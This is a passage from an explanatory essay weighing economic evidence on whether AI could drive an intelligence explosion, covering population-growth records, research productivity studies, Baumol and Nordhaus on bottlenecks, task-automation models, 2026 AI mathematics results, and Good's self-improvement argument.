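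The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. He argued that if growth had been no slower before AD 1 than after it, population would have multiplied thousands of times over in the preceding ten thousand years, which nobody believes.

Kremer's table shows how much this argument depends on the population estimate for AD 1. The table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population grew 2.5-fold in the last 1,500 years, and the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 450. The table shows only a 42-fold increase over those years, so growth must have sped up. But if there were really 255 million people in AD 1, 50% more than the table has, the later rate would imply a 30-fold increase over the earlier period. The actual increase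 would have been 64-fold, so growth would have slowed down. Christiano agreed that an error of this size was quite possible and that the data for those centuries could not settle much.

He also argued that a single curve is simpler. A theory with separate jumps needs extra numbers for the date and size of each one, so it should be preferred only if it fits much better. Garfinkel replied that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ in so many ways that one equation for all of them would be surprising. He concluded that the two accounts were "comparably plausible", which is about as much as the evidence allows. The Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* likewise calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

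In the same discussion, Roodman noted that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in full proportion to the size of the economy (a power of one), while any positive power leads to a singularity. Roodman's own estimate of the power was 0.55. He granted that acceleration may well have come in episodes, but didn't think this made another episode less likely, since Hanson's eras lead to an even more dramatic forecast than Roodman's curve.

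This last point holds only if there are more eras to come. If growth had followed a smooth law for ten thousand years, that would be some reason to expect acceleration to resume. Two or three jumps, each with its own causes, give much less reason, because the farming and industrial revolutions are poor evidence about whether there will be a third. Garfinkel's critique therefore weakens the case for extrapolation, though it can't rule out an explosion.

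### Machines in place of the missing people

Both sides of the wider argument can cite the population record. The feedback was almost certainly real, whatever the exact shape of the curve, because more people produced more ideas and better technology fed more people. But population growth stopped accelerating when families began having fewer children, so feedback that has lasted thousands of years will not necessarily continue.

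In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether machines could restore that link. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different dates. Until about 1960, doubling times fell along a fairly straight line, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but then they stopped shrinking. A reader objected that the result depended on measuring time backward from 2020, because a later end date squeezes the recent points together. Alexander pointed to another version of the chart, which uses the size of the economy instead of dates and shows the same break.

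Alexander's explanation is that economic growth used to produce its own future researchers by feeding more people. Industrial machines then did much of the work that a larger population would have done, but "tractors can't invent things". A modern society can send more of its people to college, but only until nearly everyone suited to research is already doing it.

AI could restore the link if it adds to the research workforce, as it does in Ord's model, because people can buy computers much faster than they can raise children. A richer economy could then afford more researchers again, and their discoveries could make it richer still.

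The restored loop would depend on deliberate spending, whereas in Kremer's model better harvests lead to larger populations without anyone planning it. The number of machine researchers would grow only if companies or governments kept buying chips and electricity for them, and people could decide to stop. Even if the spending continued, growth would accelerate only if the extra researchers sped up discovery more than the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it.

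## Whether new ideas become harder to find

The main economic objection to the claim that progress speeds itself up is that new ideas become harder to find. In the growth models that Paul Romer and other economists developed around 1990, each researcher raises the stock of ideas by a fixed percentage a year, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. The economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown about fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity was growing no faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones changed Romer's model to fit these facts.

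### More researchers for the same growth

Jones's version is the source of the equation that Ord and others apply to AI research, except that *A* here stands for the stock of ideas. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes it in terms of the percentage growth of ideas:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If the duplication exponent *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers, *L*, doubles the growth rate. If *λ* is 0.5, the growth rate rises by only 41%. If the difficulty exponent *β* is 0, as Romer assumed, a team that can raise productivity by 1% this year can do the same every year. If *β* is 1, the team's percentage gain halves each time the stock of ideas doubles.

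For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If the number of researchers rises by *n* percent a year, this happens when

growth rate of *A* = *λ* × *n* / *β*

If *λ* is 1, *β* is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, ideas grow by 1% a year. Kremer showed that his million-year population record fits both Romer's model and Jones's, so it can't be used to choose between them.

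Research effort could also rise without ideas becoming harder to find if researchers spread out over more products. In models that Alwyn Young and others proposed in the 1990s, a larger population develops more kinds of goods, so each good keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same rate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objected that this works only if the number of goods rises in exact proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, the number of researchers per good keeps growing and progress accelerates. If it rises faster, researchers per good decline and progress on each good gradually stops. Economists can settle this dispute with records for single products, but not with economy-wide totals.

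### Eighteen times the effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) collected records of this kind. They defined research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage improvement divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, so a million dollars of equipment counts as much as a million dollars of salaries.

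"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is best known for its case study of Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the density of chips grew by a steady 35% a year, doubling about every two years. But by 2014, companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC were putting in 18 times as much research effort as the industry had in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its starting level, halving about every ten years.

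The table shows smoothed versions of these figures. Its last column is an estimate, based on Jones's equation, of how dense chips would have become if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level.

| Years after 1971 | Chip density | Research effort | Research productivity | Density with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 2.0 | 51% | 14 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3.8 | 26% | 81 |
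| 30 | about 33,000 | 7.5 | 13% | about 300 |
| 43 | about 3 million | 18 | 5.6% | about 1,100 |

Chip density, plotted alone, would have shown a perfect exponential. If research effort had stayed constant, density would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of three-million-fold, and by 2014 it would have been doubling only every eight years. Kurzweil's first feedback loop, in which better tools speed up the work, was too weak to sustain the exponential on its own. His second loop, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, fits this record well.

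The size of the fall depends on which companies are included. The blog Nintil notes that including Intel sharply lowers the estimate, and raises the possibility that some companies got worse at research. Bloom and colleagues tried several combinations of companies, and their baseline is near the middle of the results.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports falling research productivity in crops and medicine. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose fairly steadily, while research on improving the seeds grew by a factor of three to more than 25, depending on the crop and the measure. The number of new drugs approved per researcher fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. For cancer, the paper compares gains in survival with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but only a little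 over one in 2006. Before that decline, research productivity for cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s.

Research effort across the US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen about 41-fold, halving roughly every 13 years. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found similar declines among Chinese and German firms in *A global decline in research productivity?* (2020).

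### What counts as harder

The disagreement is partly about whether to measure progress by percentage growth or absolute gains. In an illustration from the OECD, total US agricultural research stays roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rise by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Yields start at about 100 bushels and end near 150, so their annual growth rate falls from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling research productivity, but other economists see constant effort producing constant gains. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark.

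If constant research effort produces constant absolute gains, *β* is 1. With *λ* set to 1, Jones estimates *β* at about 0.2 for chip density and about 3 for the US economy. Each researcher was adding far more transistors to a chip in 2014 than in 1971, so research productivity on chips rose in absolute terms even though it fell in percentage terms. For the US economy, gains per researcher fell by both measures.

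Some researchers accept that productivity growth has been weak but look for a cause other than new ideas becoming harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately studied how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth, using 45 years of patent records for all US firms. They found that firms were getting more patents per unit of research, and that firms whose patents grew faster still had faster growth in output per worker. The growth that patents did not account for had declined.

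*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that the effect of a manufacturing firm's research on its productivity rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It proposes that overall growth has been weak because rivals now make each firm's research obsolete sooner. An essay in Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

Patents are a poor measure of ideas, though. Jones notes that most firms never patent anything, and that more than 70% of US corporate patents come from manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of the workforce. Changes in the law also make a patent from 1980 hard to compare with one from 2020. The manufacturing study avoids these problems by measuring productivity directly, but a firm can profit from overtaking a rival without advancing the whole industry much. Both studies give good reason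 to doubt that scarce ideas explain the entire slowdown, but neither is evidence that constant research would have kept the economy growing at a constant rate.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar argument about science in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. They thought that a "complexity brake" slows progress in understanding a complicated system, because each discovery reveals more to explain. Their main example was the brain. They wrote that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

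AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* explains how this leads to a forecast. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. Scientists could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that a detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of scientific progress, which he did not expect.

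Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. His main reply was that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The human genome contains only about 50 million bytes after compression, so he argued that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. The genome's size does limit how much information the initial design can contain, but the finished brain could still be hard to understand, just as players spent centuries working out how to play chess well even though its rules fit on a page.

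The dispute mattered less for AI than either side expected. Most of the large advances since 2011 came from training neural networks on huge datasets, which is closest to the third route. Engineers still only partly understand both brains and trained networks. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but the brake they described did not stop people from reaching similar abilities another way.

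### Linear science

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) extended the objection to science in general. He noted that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. In his view, better tools and more scientists only just make up for the rising difficulty of making discoveries, so progress is linear.

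Chollet illustrated this with a simulated field of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each spends 100 units of effort on the most valuable discoveries still within reach. On average, the first collects 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this decline exponential, but an exponential decline from 801 to 310 would continue to 120. The model also leaves out the feedback under dispute, since no discovery reduces the effort another one requires. Chollet allows for new paradigms that open up more discoveries, but he assumes that they become less valuable in the same way.

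Chollet's model of a self-improving AI includes feedback, because the AI works faster as it learns. But each discovery adds only a fixed fraction of the knowledge added by the one before, so total knowledge can never pass a ceiling, and progress must eventually slow to nothing. Chollet grants that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain. He doesn't estimate how many do, so the model allows for an enormous intelligence explosion that eventually ends.

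Chollet's "impact", like Kurzweil's "rate of progress", has no unit. Chollet later cited a 2018 survey in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. Physicists rated those of the 1910s to 1930s most highly. This supports his view of physics, but he applied the same view to his own field, AI. In August 2012 he wrote that AI had made slow, linear progress since the 1950s. About two months later, a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which started a period of much faster progress.

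### The great inventions

The economist Robert Gordon tied the slowdown to particular inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional. Electricity, cars, running water, sewers, telephones and antibiotics changed nearly every part of daily life, while progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information technology. Many of the earlier gains could happen only once, such as when piped water freed households from carrying buckets.

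Gordon measured total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the United States it grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, but only 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.03% over the next ten years, as companies adopted the internet, then fell to 0.40% in the decade to 2014. These figures support the same conclusion as Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother, and are far better evidence for it.

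It is less useful as a forecast. *Draft for comment*, a blog post arguing that harder ideas do not imply stagnation, contrasts Gordon with the economist Tyler Cowen, who also thinks that America has used up its easy sources of growth but expects it to recover eventually. The great inventions themselves came after centuries of much slower growth, so difficulty has not risen smoothly. A new field sometimes brings many easy discoveries, and a single *β* for a whole century averages out these changes.

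### Disruptive papers and missing references

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to look for a slowdown. They scored 45 million papers from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing the works it built on, as though it had replaced them, and low if they cite both. The average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and the average for patents fell steeply from 1980.

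In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues traced much of this decline to gaps in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, later papers cannot appear to cite those references alongside it, so the paper automatically gets the top score of 1. Old records have more of these gaps, which makes old papers look more disruptive. Park and his co-authors replied that a decline remains after they adjust for the problem. The steepness of the original decline is therefore poor evidence of how much science has slowed.

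*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), a review, reports that the number of papers per researcher has risen sharply, with no similar gain in novelty or disruption. On novelty and disruption, it cites Park and his co-authors, whose data end in 2010, long before scientists used generative AI. The review also describes a more basic difficulty, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute. Every human scientist has to start from the beginning, whereas a company can copy an AI system once it has trained it.

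### When progress supplies the researchers

Critics of the intelligence explosion, including the philosopher David Thorstad, cite falling research productivity as an argument against it. Falling productivity is strong evidence against the claim that progress accelerates without added effort. If chipmakers had kept the same number of researchers they had in 1971, even with better tools, they would have fallen behind Moore's law by a factor of nearly 3,000.

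The same evidence suggests that growth will slow if it relies on human researchers alone. Jones attributes only about 20% of US economic growth since 1950 to population growth. More than 80% came from better education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people in research, and none of these can rise forever. US research employment grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 but by 2.1% a year afterwards. In his model, a permanent slowdown of that size lowers long-run growth by the same proportion, 38%. If the population shrank indefinitely, knowledge would approach a fixed level.

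The number of researchers could still grow. Fewer than ten million people worldwide do research full time, and women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016. Jones estimates that having seven times as many researchers would eventually raise incomes by about 91%. However, it would not make growth permanently faster.

The objection is much weaker if each improvement also adds researchers, as in Ord's model of automated research. Suppose *λ* is 1. If *β* is 0.2, each doubling of an AI system's capability doubles the number of machine researchers but makes each one about 13% less productive, so growth becomes 1.74 times as fast. If *β* is 3, each researcher's productivity falls to an eighth and growth slows to a quarter of its previous rate. If *β* is 1, productivity halves as the number of researchers doubles, so the two effects cancel.

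Research productivity falls in all three cases, including the one that leads to an explosion. A decline alone therefore doesn't rule out self-feeding acceleration. To rule it out, the returns to research, *r*, have to be below 1, which in this example means that productivity falls by more than half each time capability doubles.

Jones's estimates imply an *r* of about 5 for chip density and about a third for the economy. Neither number can be used for AI research, where the improvement that matters is in how much research an AI system can do. Denser chips did not double the number of chip designers with each generation, and three million times as many transistors did not make the economy anything like three million times as productive.

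Jones also considers what happens if machines do a share *α* of research tasks and people do the rest, with the economy buying machines in proportion to its output. Growth then becomes explosive once *α* reaches *β*. In his example *β* is two thirds, so automating two thirds of research tasks would be enough. But he estimates that *β* is about 3 for the economy, and *α* cannot exceed 1, so on that estimate even full automation of research would not be enough. If machines also replaced people in producing goods, growth in his model would still become explosive, as long as there was no limit to how productive ideas could become. If there were a limit, technology would reach it in finite time, and growth would then come from building more machines.

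Jones points out that computers, lasers, DNA sequencers and the internet have automated parts of research over the past century, yet US growth has not sped up. One possible explanation is that growth would have slowed without them. Another, from his work with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, is that the tasks left to people are essential and hard to speed up, so they limit growth however fast machines do the rest.

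## Whether bottlenecks hold back economic growth

Suppose a job consists of two tasks that take an hour each. A machine that does one of them a thousand times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to just over 60, making the whole job 1.998 times as fast. No machine for that task, however fast, could make the job more than twice as fast, because the other task still takes an hour. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and economists call the slow task a weak link.

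When machines take over a job task by task, most of the speedup comes from the last few tasks. If a job has twenty equal tasks and machines do ten of them instantly, the job goes twice as fast. With seventeen instant tasks it goes almost seven times as fast, and with nineteen, twenty times as fast. If all twenty are instant, there is no limit. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, makes the same point about pilots. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when a drone needs none.

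### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described an economy-wide version of this in the 1960s. A string quartet needs the same four players and the same half hour to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' wages have risen anyway, because musicians could otherwise leave for industries where each worker now produces far more. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying about as many concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to the part of the economy where productivity improves least.

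Overall productivity growth slows as spending shifts toward industries where productivity rises more slowly. Suppose productivity rises by 10% a year in one half of the economy and not at all in the other, and people always want the two halves' products in the same proportion. Overall productivity grows by almost 5% in the first year. After thirty years, the fast half's products have become so cheap that they account for only 5% of spending, and overall productivity growth has fallen to about 0.5% a year.

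How bad the disease gets depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. Suppose the price of one product halves relative to another. If the elasticity is 1, buyers purchase twice as much of it relative to the other product, so they divide their spending as before. If the elasticity is below 1, they purchase less than twice as much and the cheaper product's share of spending shrinks, while above 1 its share grows.

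The table applies this to two tasks that start with equal shares of the cost, after one of them becomes a thousand times cheaper.

| Elasticity of substitution | Overall productivity rises | Slow task's share of the cost | Ceiling, even if the fast task became free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.0 times | 99.9% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 97% | 4 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 50% | none |
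| 1.25 | 120 times | 15% | none |
| 2 | 500 times | 0.1% | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs is below 1, even infinitely fast machines would add very little to what the thousandfold improvement has already achieved. We can therefore infer little about the economy from the speed of computers unless we also know how well they can replace other inputs.

### Nordhaus's tests

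Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, used US data to study whether bottlenecks hold back growth. He first looked at consumer spending in 89 categories, with records going back to 1929. As Baumol would have expected, the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, but this slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1% a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share of spending rose while its prices fell.

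Even very flexible consumers could not cause a singularity, because overall growth would only rise to that of the fastest sector. Production is different, because firms use computers and software to make more computers and software. If firms can easily substitute this "information capital" for labour, it makes up a growing share of production and the economy increasingly consists of information capital reproducing itself. In Nordhaus's simulation, with a fixed number of workers, capital that becomes 10% more productive each year and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, the model doesn't require machines that design better machines at a rising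 pace.

Nordhaus then looked for six signs that the US economy was on this path. He defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous: close to 1 | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | 1890–2014 | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | – |
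| Capital's share of income is rising | 1948–2015 | Weakly positive: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | 1960–2012 | Weakly positive | More than 100 years away |
| Official figures hide fast gains, which then show up in industries outside IT | Through 2014 | Negative | – |

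The economy therefore passed two of the six tests, both weakly. Nordhaus got the dates by extending each rising trend in a straight line to 80%, the level at which growth exceeded 20% a year in his simulation. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

The tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way in 2015, but weaker evidence about when one might begin, because the early stages of an explosion look unremarkable in his model. If capital starts with 40% of income, his formula implies that its share at first rises by 0.5 to 1 percentage points a year, which is close to the trend he found in the data. Even so, the explosion in his simulation takes about 70 years.

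He also had to assume that future machines will replace workers about as easily as past ones did. If a system learned to do jobs that no earlier computer could do, the elasticity would rise, and data from before 2015 could not show that in advance.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates Nordhaus's exercise with twelve indicators, including three of his. As of July 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". It rated two indicators as strong evidence (capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets), four as mild, and six as neutral, including growth in output and in productivity.

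An indicator can earn the lab's top rating, "strong", without accelerating. The lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the trend had gone flat in 2010, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace can qualify. The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because it is unclear which way the ratio would move. If machines no longer needed workers, each unit of capital might produce more, and the ratio would fall.

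### When machines can do every task

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) divides production into tasks to examine what determines the elasticity. It builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which the tasks left to people can limit growth. Growth in that model can still become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

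In Jones and Tonetti's version, a machine can completely replace a person at any one task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, for example, their formula becomes

output = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + 1/*Y*₃ + ...)

where each *Y* is the amount of one task. If every task but one becomes infinite, every fraction but one disappears, and output equals the amount of the remaining task. The only ways to raise output further are to get better at that task or to give it to a machine.

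When machines get cheaper, firms give them more tasks, so capital can replace labour more easily than one task can replace another. For Nordhaus's first test, this means that bottlenecks between tasks can be strong even if the elasticity between capital and labour is near 1. Estimates of that elasticity also vary. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Alwyn Young that puts it at 0.4 to 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti's history of US business since 1950 suggests that automation mattered mostly because machines kept improving after they took over a task. When a firm switches, the machine costs as much as the worker, so the firm gains nothing at first. But machines then improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if the machines they already had kept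 improving at the usual pace. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks firms had automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

They then ran the model forward, including a loop in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but the explosion comes only after machines have taken over the last weak links. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

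*AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses weak links to explain why having 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s has not made computer users 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but Jones adds that somebody still has to decide which one to invert.

Weak links may also help explain a slowdown that has puzzled Kurzweil. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes him admitting in 2024 that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, which he called "one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade". The slowdown is much less mysterious if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because computing could then become a thousand times cheaper and mainly shrink as a share of costs.

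The case for explosive growth is based on the possibility that no tasks will be left for people. Jones and Tonetti list Davidson's 2021 report, a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu and a 2025 model from Epoch AI among the works that take this possibility seriously. At present, doubling an economy's machines without adding workers yields much less than twice the output, because there are not enough people to run them. If machines could do everything workers do, including building and repairing machines, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Investors could then accumulate labour in the same way as capital.

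Suppose each unit of capital produces *c* units of output a year, and people reinvest a share *s* of that output. If we ignore wear and tear, capital and output both grow at the rate

growth = *s* × *c*

With *s* at 25% and *c* at 0.4, growth stays at 10% a year even without new ideas. If better technology doubles *c*, growth rises to 20%. Continuing technological progress therefore makes growth faster than exponential, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains. It would also restore the link between output and workers that the demographic transition broke.

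### Where the economists disagree

Weak links and explosive growth are compatible, since growth in Jones and Tonetti's own model explodes once machines can do everything. The dispute is mostly about how soon that will happen, if ever, and how much the remaining tasks will hold back growth until then.

Some of the disagreement is about how soon automation will come. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest Jones and Tonetti scenario it discusses reaches 13%. The blogger accepts much of their reasoning but expects automation earlier than they allow for.

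Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups differ mainly in how seriously they take bottlenecks. An optimist might expect firms to redesign a process to avoid its slow step, which amounts to assuming a higher elasticity of substitution. Someone who trusts past estimates of that elasticity will expect the step to remain essential. Both could be right about different industries, since a bank might replace its branches with an app while a hospital still has to perform operations.

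Economists also disagree about whether people will always have something essential to do. Nordhaus suggests that AI would have to "lay hands on patients, read bedtime stories to children, and select presidential candidates". Even if machines could do all of these, many people might still prefer a human. Whether that preference would limit growth depends on how much of their income people spent on human company and whether they would accept a cheap substitute. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo add that innovation keeps creating new tasks for people. Nordhaus answers that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than anyone could create new ones.

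Labour may not be the last bottleneck, either, because production also needs land, energy and minerals. Nordhaus thinks miniaturization could get around such limits, because the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. But the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by only 1.7% a year in Smil's figures, and a self-reproducing stock of machines would need a lot of steel.

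The historical evidence favours the economists who stress bottlenecks, but all of it comes from economies in which people still did many essential tasks. It therefore supports a forecast of slow growth while automation is partial, and is little help in predicting what would follow full automation. Even for the next decade, estimates differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 points.

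Many economists take the more dramatic possibility seriously without claiming that it has begun. Less than two weeks after the tracker's July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Sixteen Nobel laureates were among the signatories, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, helped to organise the statement.

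### Mathematics and the economy in 2026

In 2026 mathematics sped up far more than the rest of the economy. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer between 1992 and 2025, so the pace rose at least 68-fold. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all.

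Solutions also became cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in October. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

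The economy changed much less over the same period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures productivity as how much American businesses outside farming produce per hour of work. According to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but was only 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

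Figures for a single quarter are a poor guide. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a month earlier that the bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%. Growth in total output is just as erratic. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows that growth also jumped from 0.1% to 4% in early 2025 and was back at 0.2% by the end of that year. Rising investment contributed to the latest increase. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if its computers never make anyone more productive.

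AI may still be responsible for some of the recent gain. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" after years of investment in AI. He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation, that firms may simply have been shedding workers they no longer needed after the pandemic. Output kept growing at about its earlier pace through 2025, while firms added far fewer hours of work. Growth in capital had slowed too, which is hard to reconcile with a large technological change.

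One of the trends Nordhaus measured, the rise in capital's share of income, has continued. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the bureau's records began in 1947. The other 47.3% went to capital, which he defines broadly as all other income. If capital's share keeps rising at the pace he measured, it will reach 80% around 2096, close to his original estimate.

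Manufacturing contrasts most sharply with mathematics. Manufacturing productivity was 0.1% lower than a year earlier and has grown by 0.3% a year since late 2019. It grew even more slowly between 2007 and 2019, so the recent slow growth is not evidence that AI has failed. A factory has to test a new process on real materials, wait for equipment and retrain its staff, and AI can shorten only some of these steps. In medicine, designing a drug faster with a computer does not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

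Mathematics was unusually easy to speed up because its problems have exact statements, proofs need no laboratory, and computers can check many of the answers. The results are strong evidence against the idea that hard research must advance at a human pace, but they came from a field with few of the bottlenecks that slow other fields. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on nine out of ten of the problems it received.

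The direct effect on the economy is also tiny, because hardly anyone spends money on theorems. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical uses for the October results, although he expects mathematics to help the rest of science and technology eventually. He thinks people could do a great deal with the new ideas once they understood them. That makes understanding the next bottleneck, unless people hand that task to machines too. The economic figures run only to the end of September, before OpenAI released its results and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, so they can't show what these discoveries will lead to.

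A burst of progress in one field matters far more if that field can remove bottlenecks in others. AI research might be such a field, because better AI systems can take over more tasks throughout the economy. Programmers can also test much of their work quickly, though large experiments need scarce computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the 2019 task model to AI research and finds the same weak links. No matter how efficient AI systems become at the tasks they can already do, the tasks that only people can do will eventually hold back progress unless AI takes them over fast enough.

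## AI that improves AI

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps.

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design still better ones, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

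The fourth step holds only if the improvements do not shrink too quickly. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but did not explain why the improvements would keep their size.

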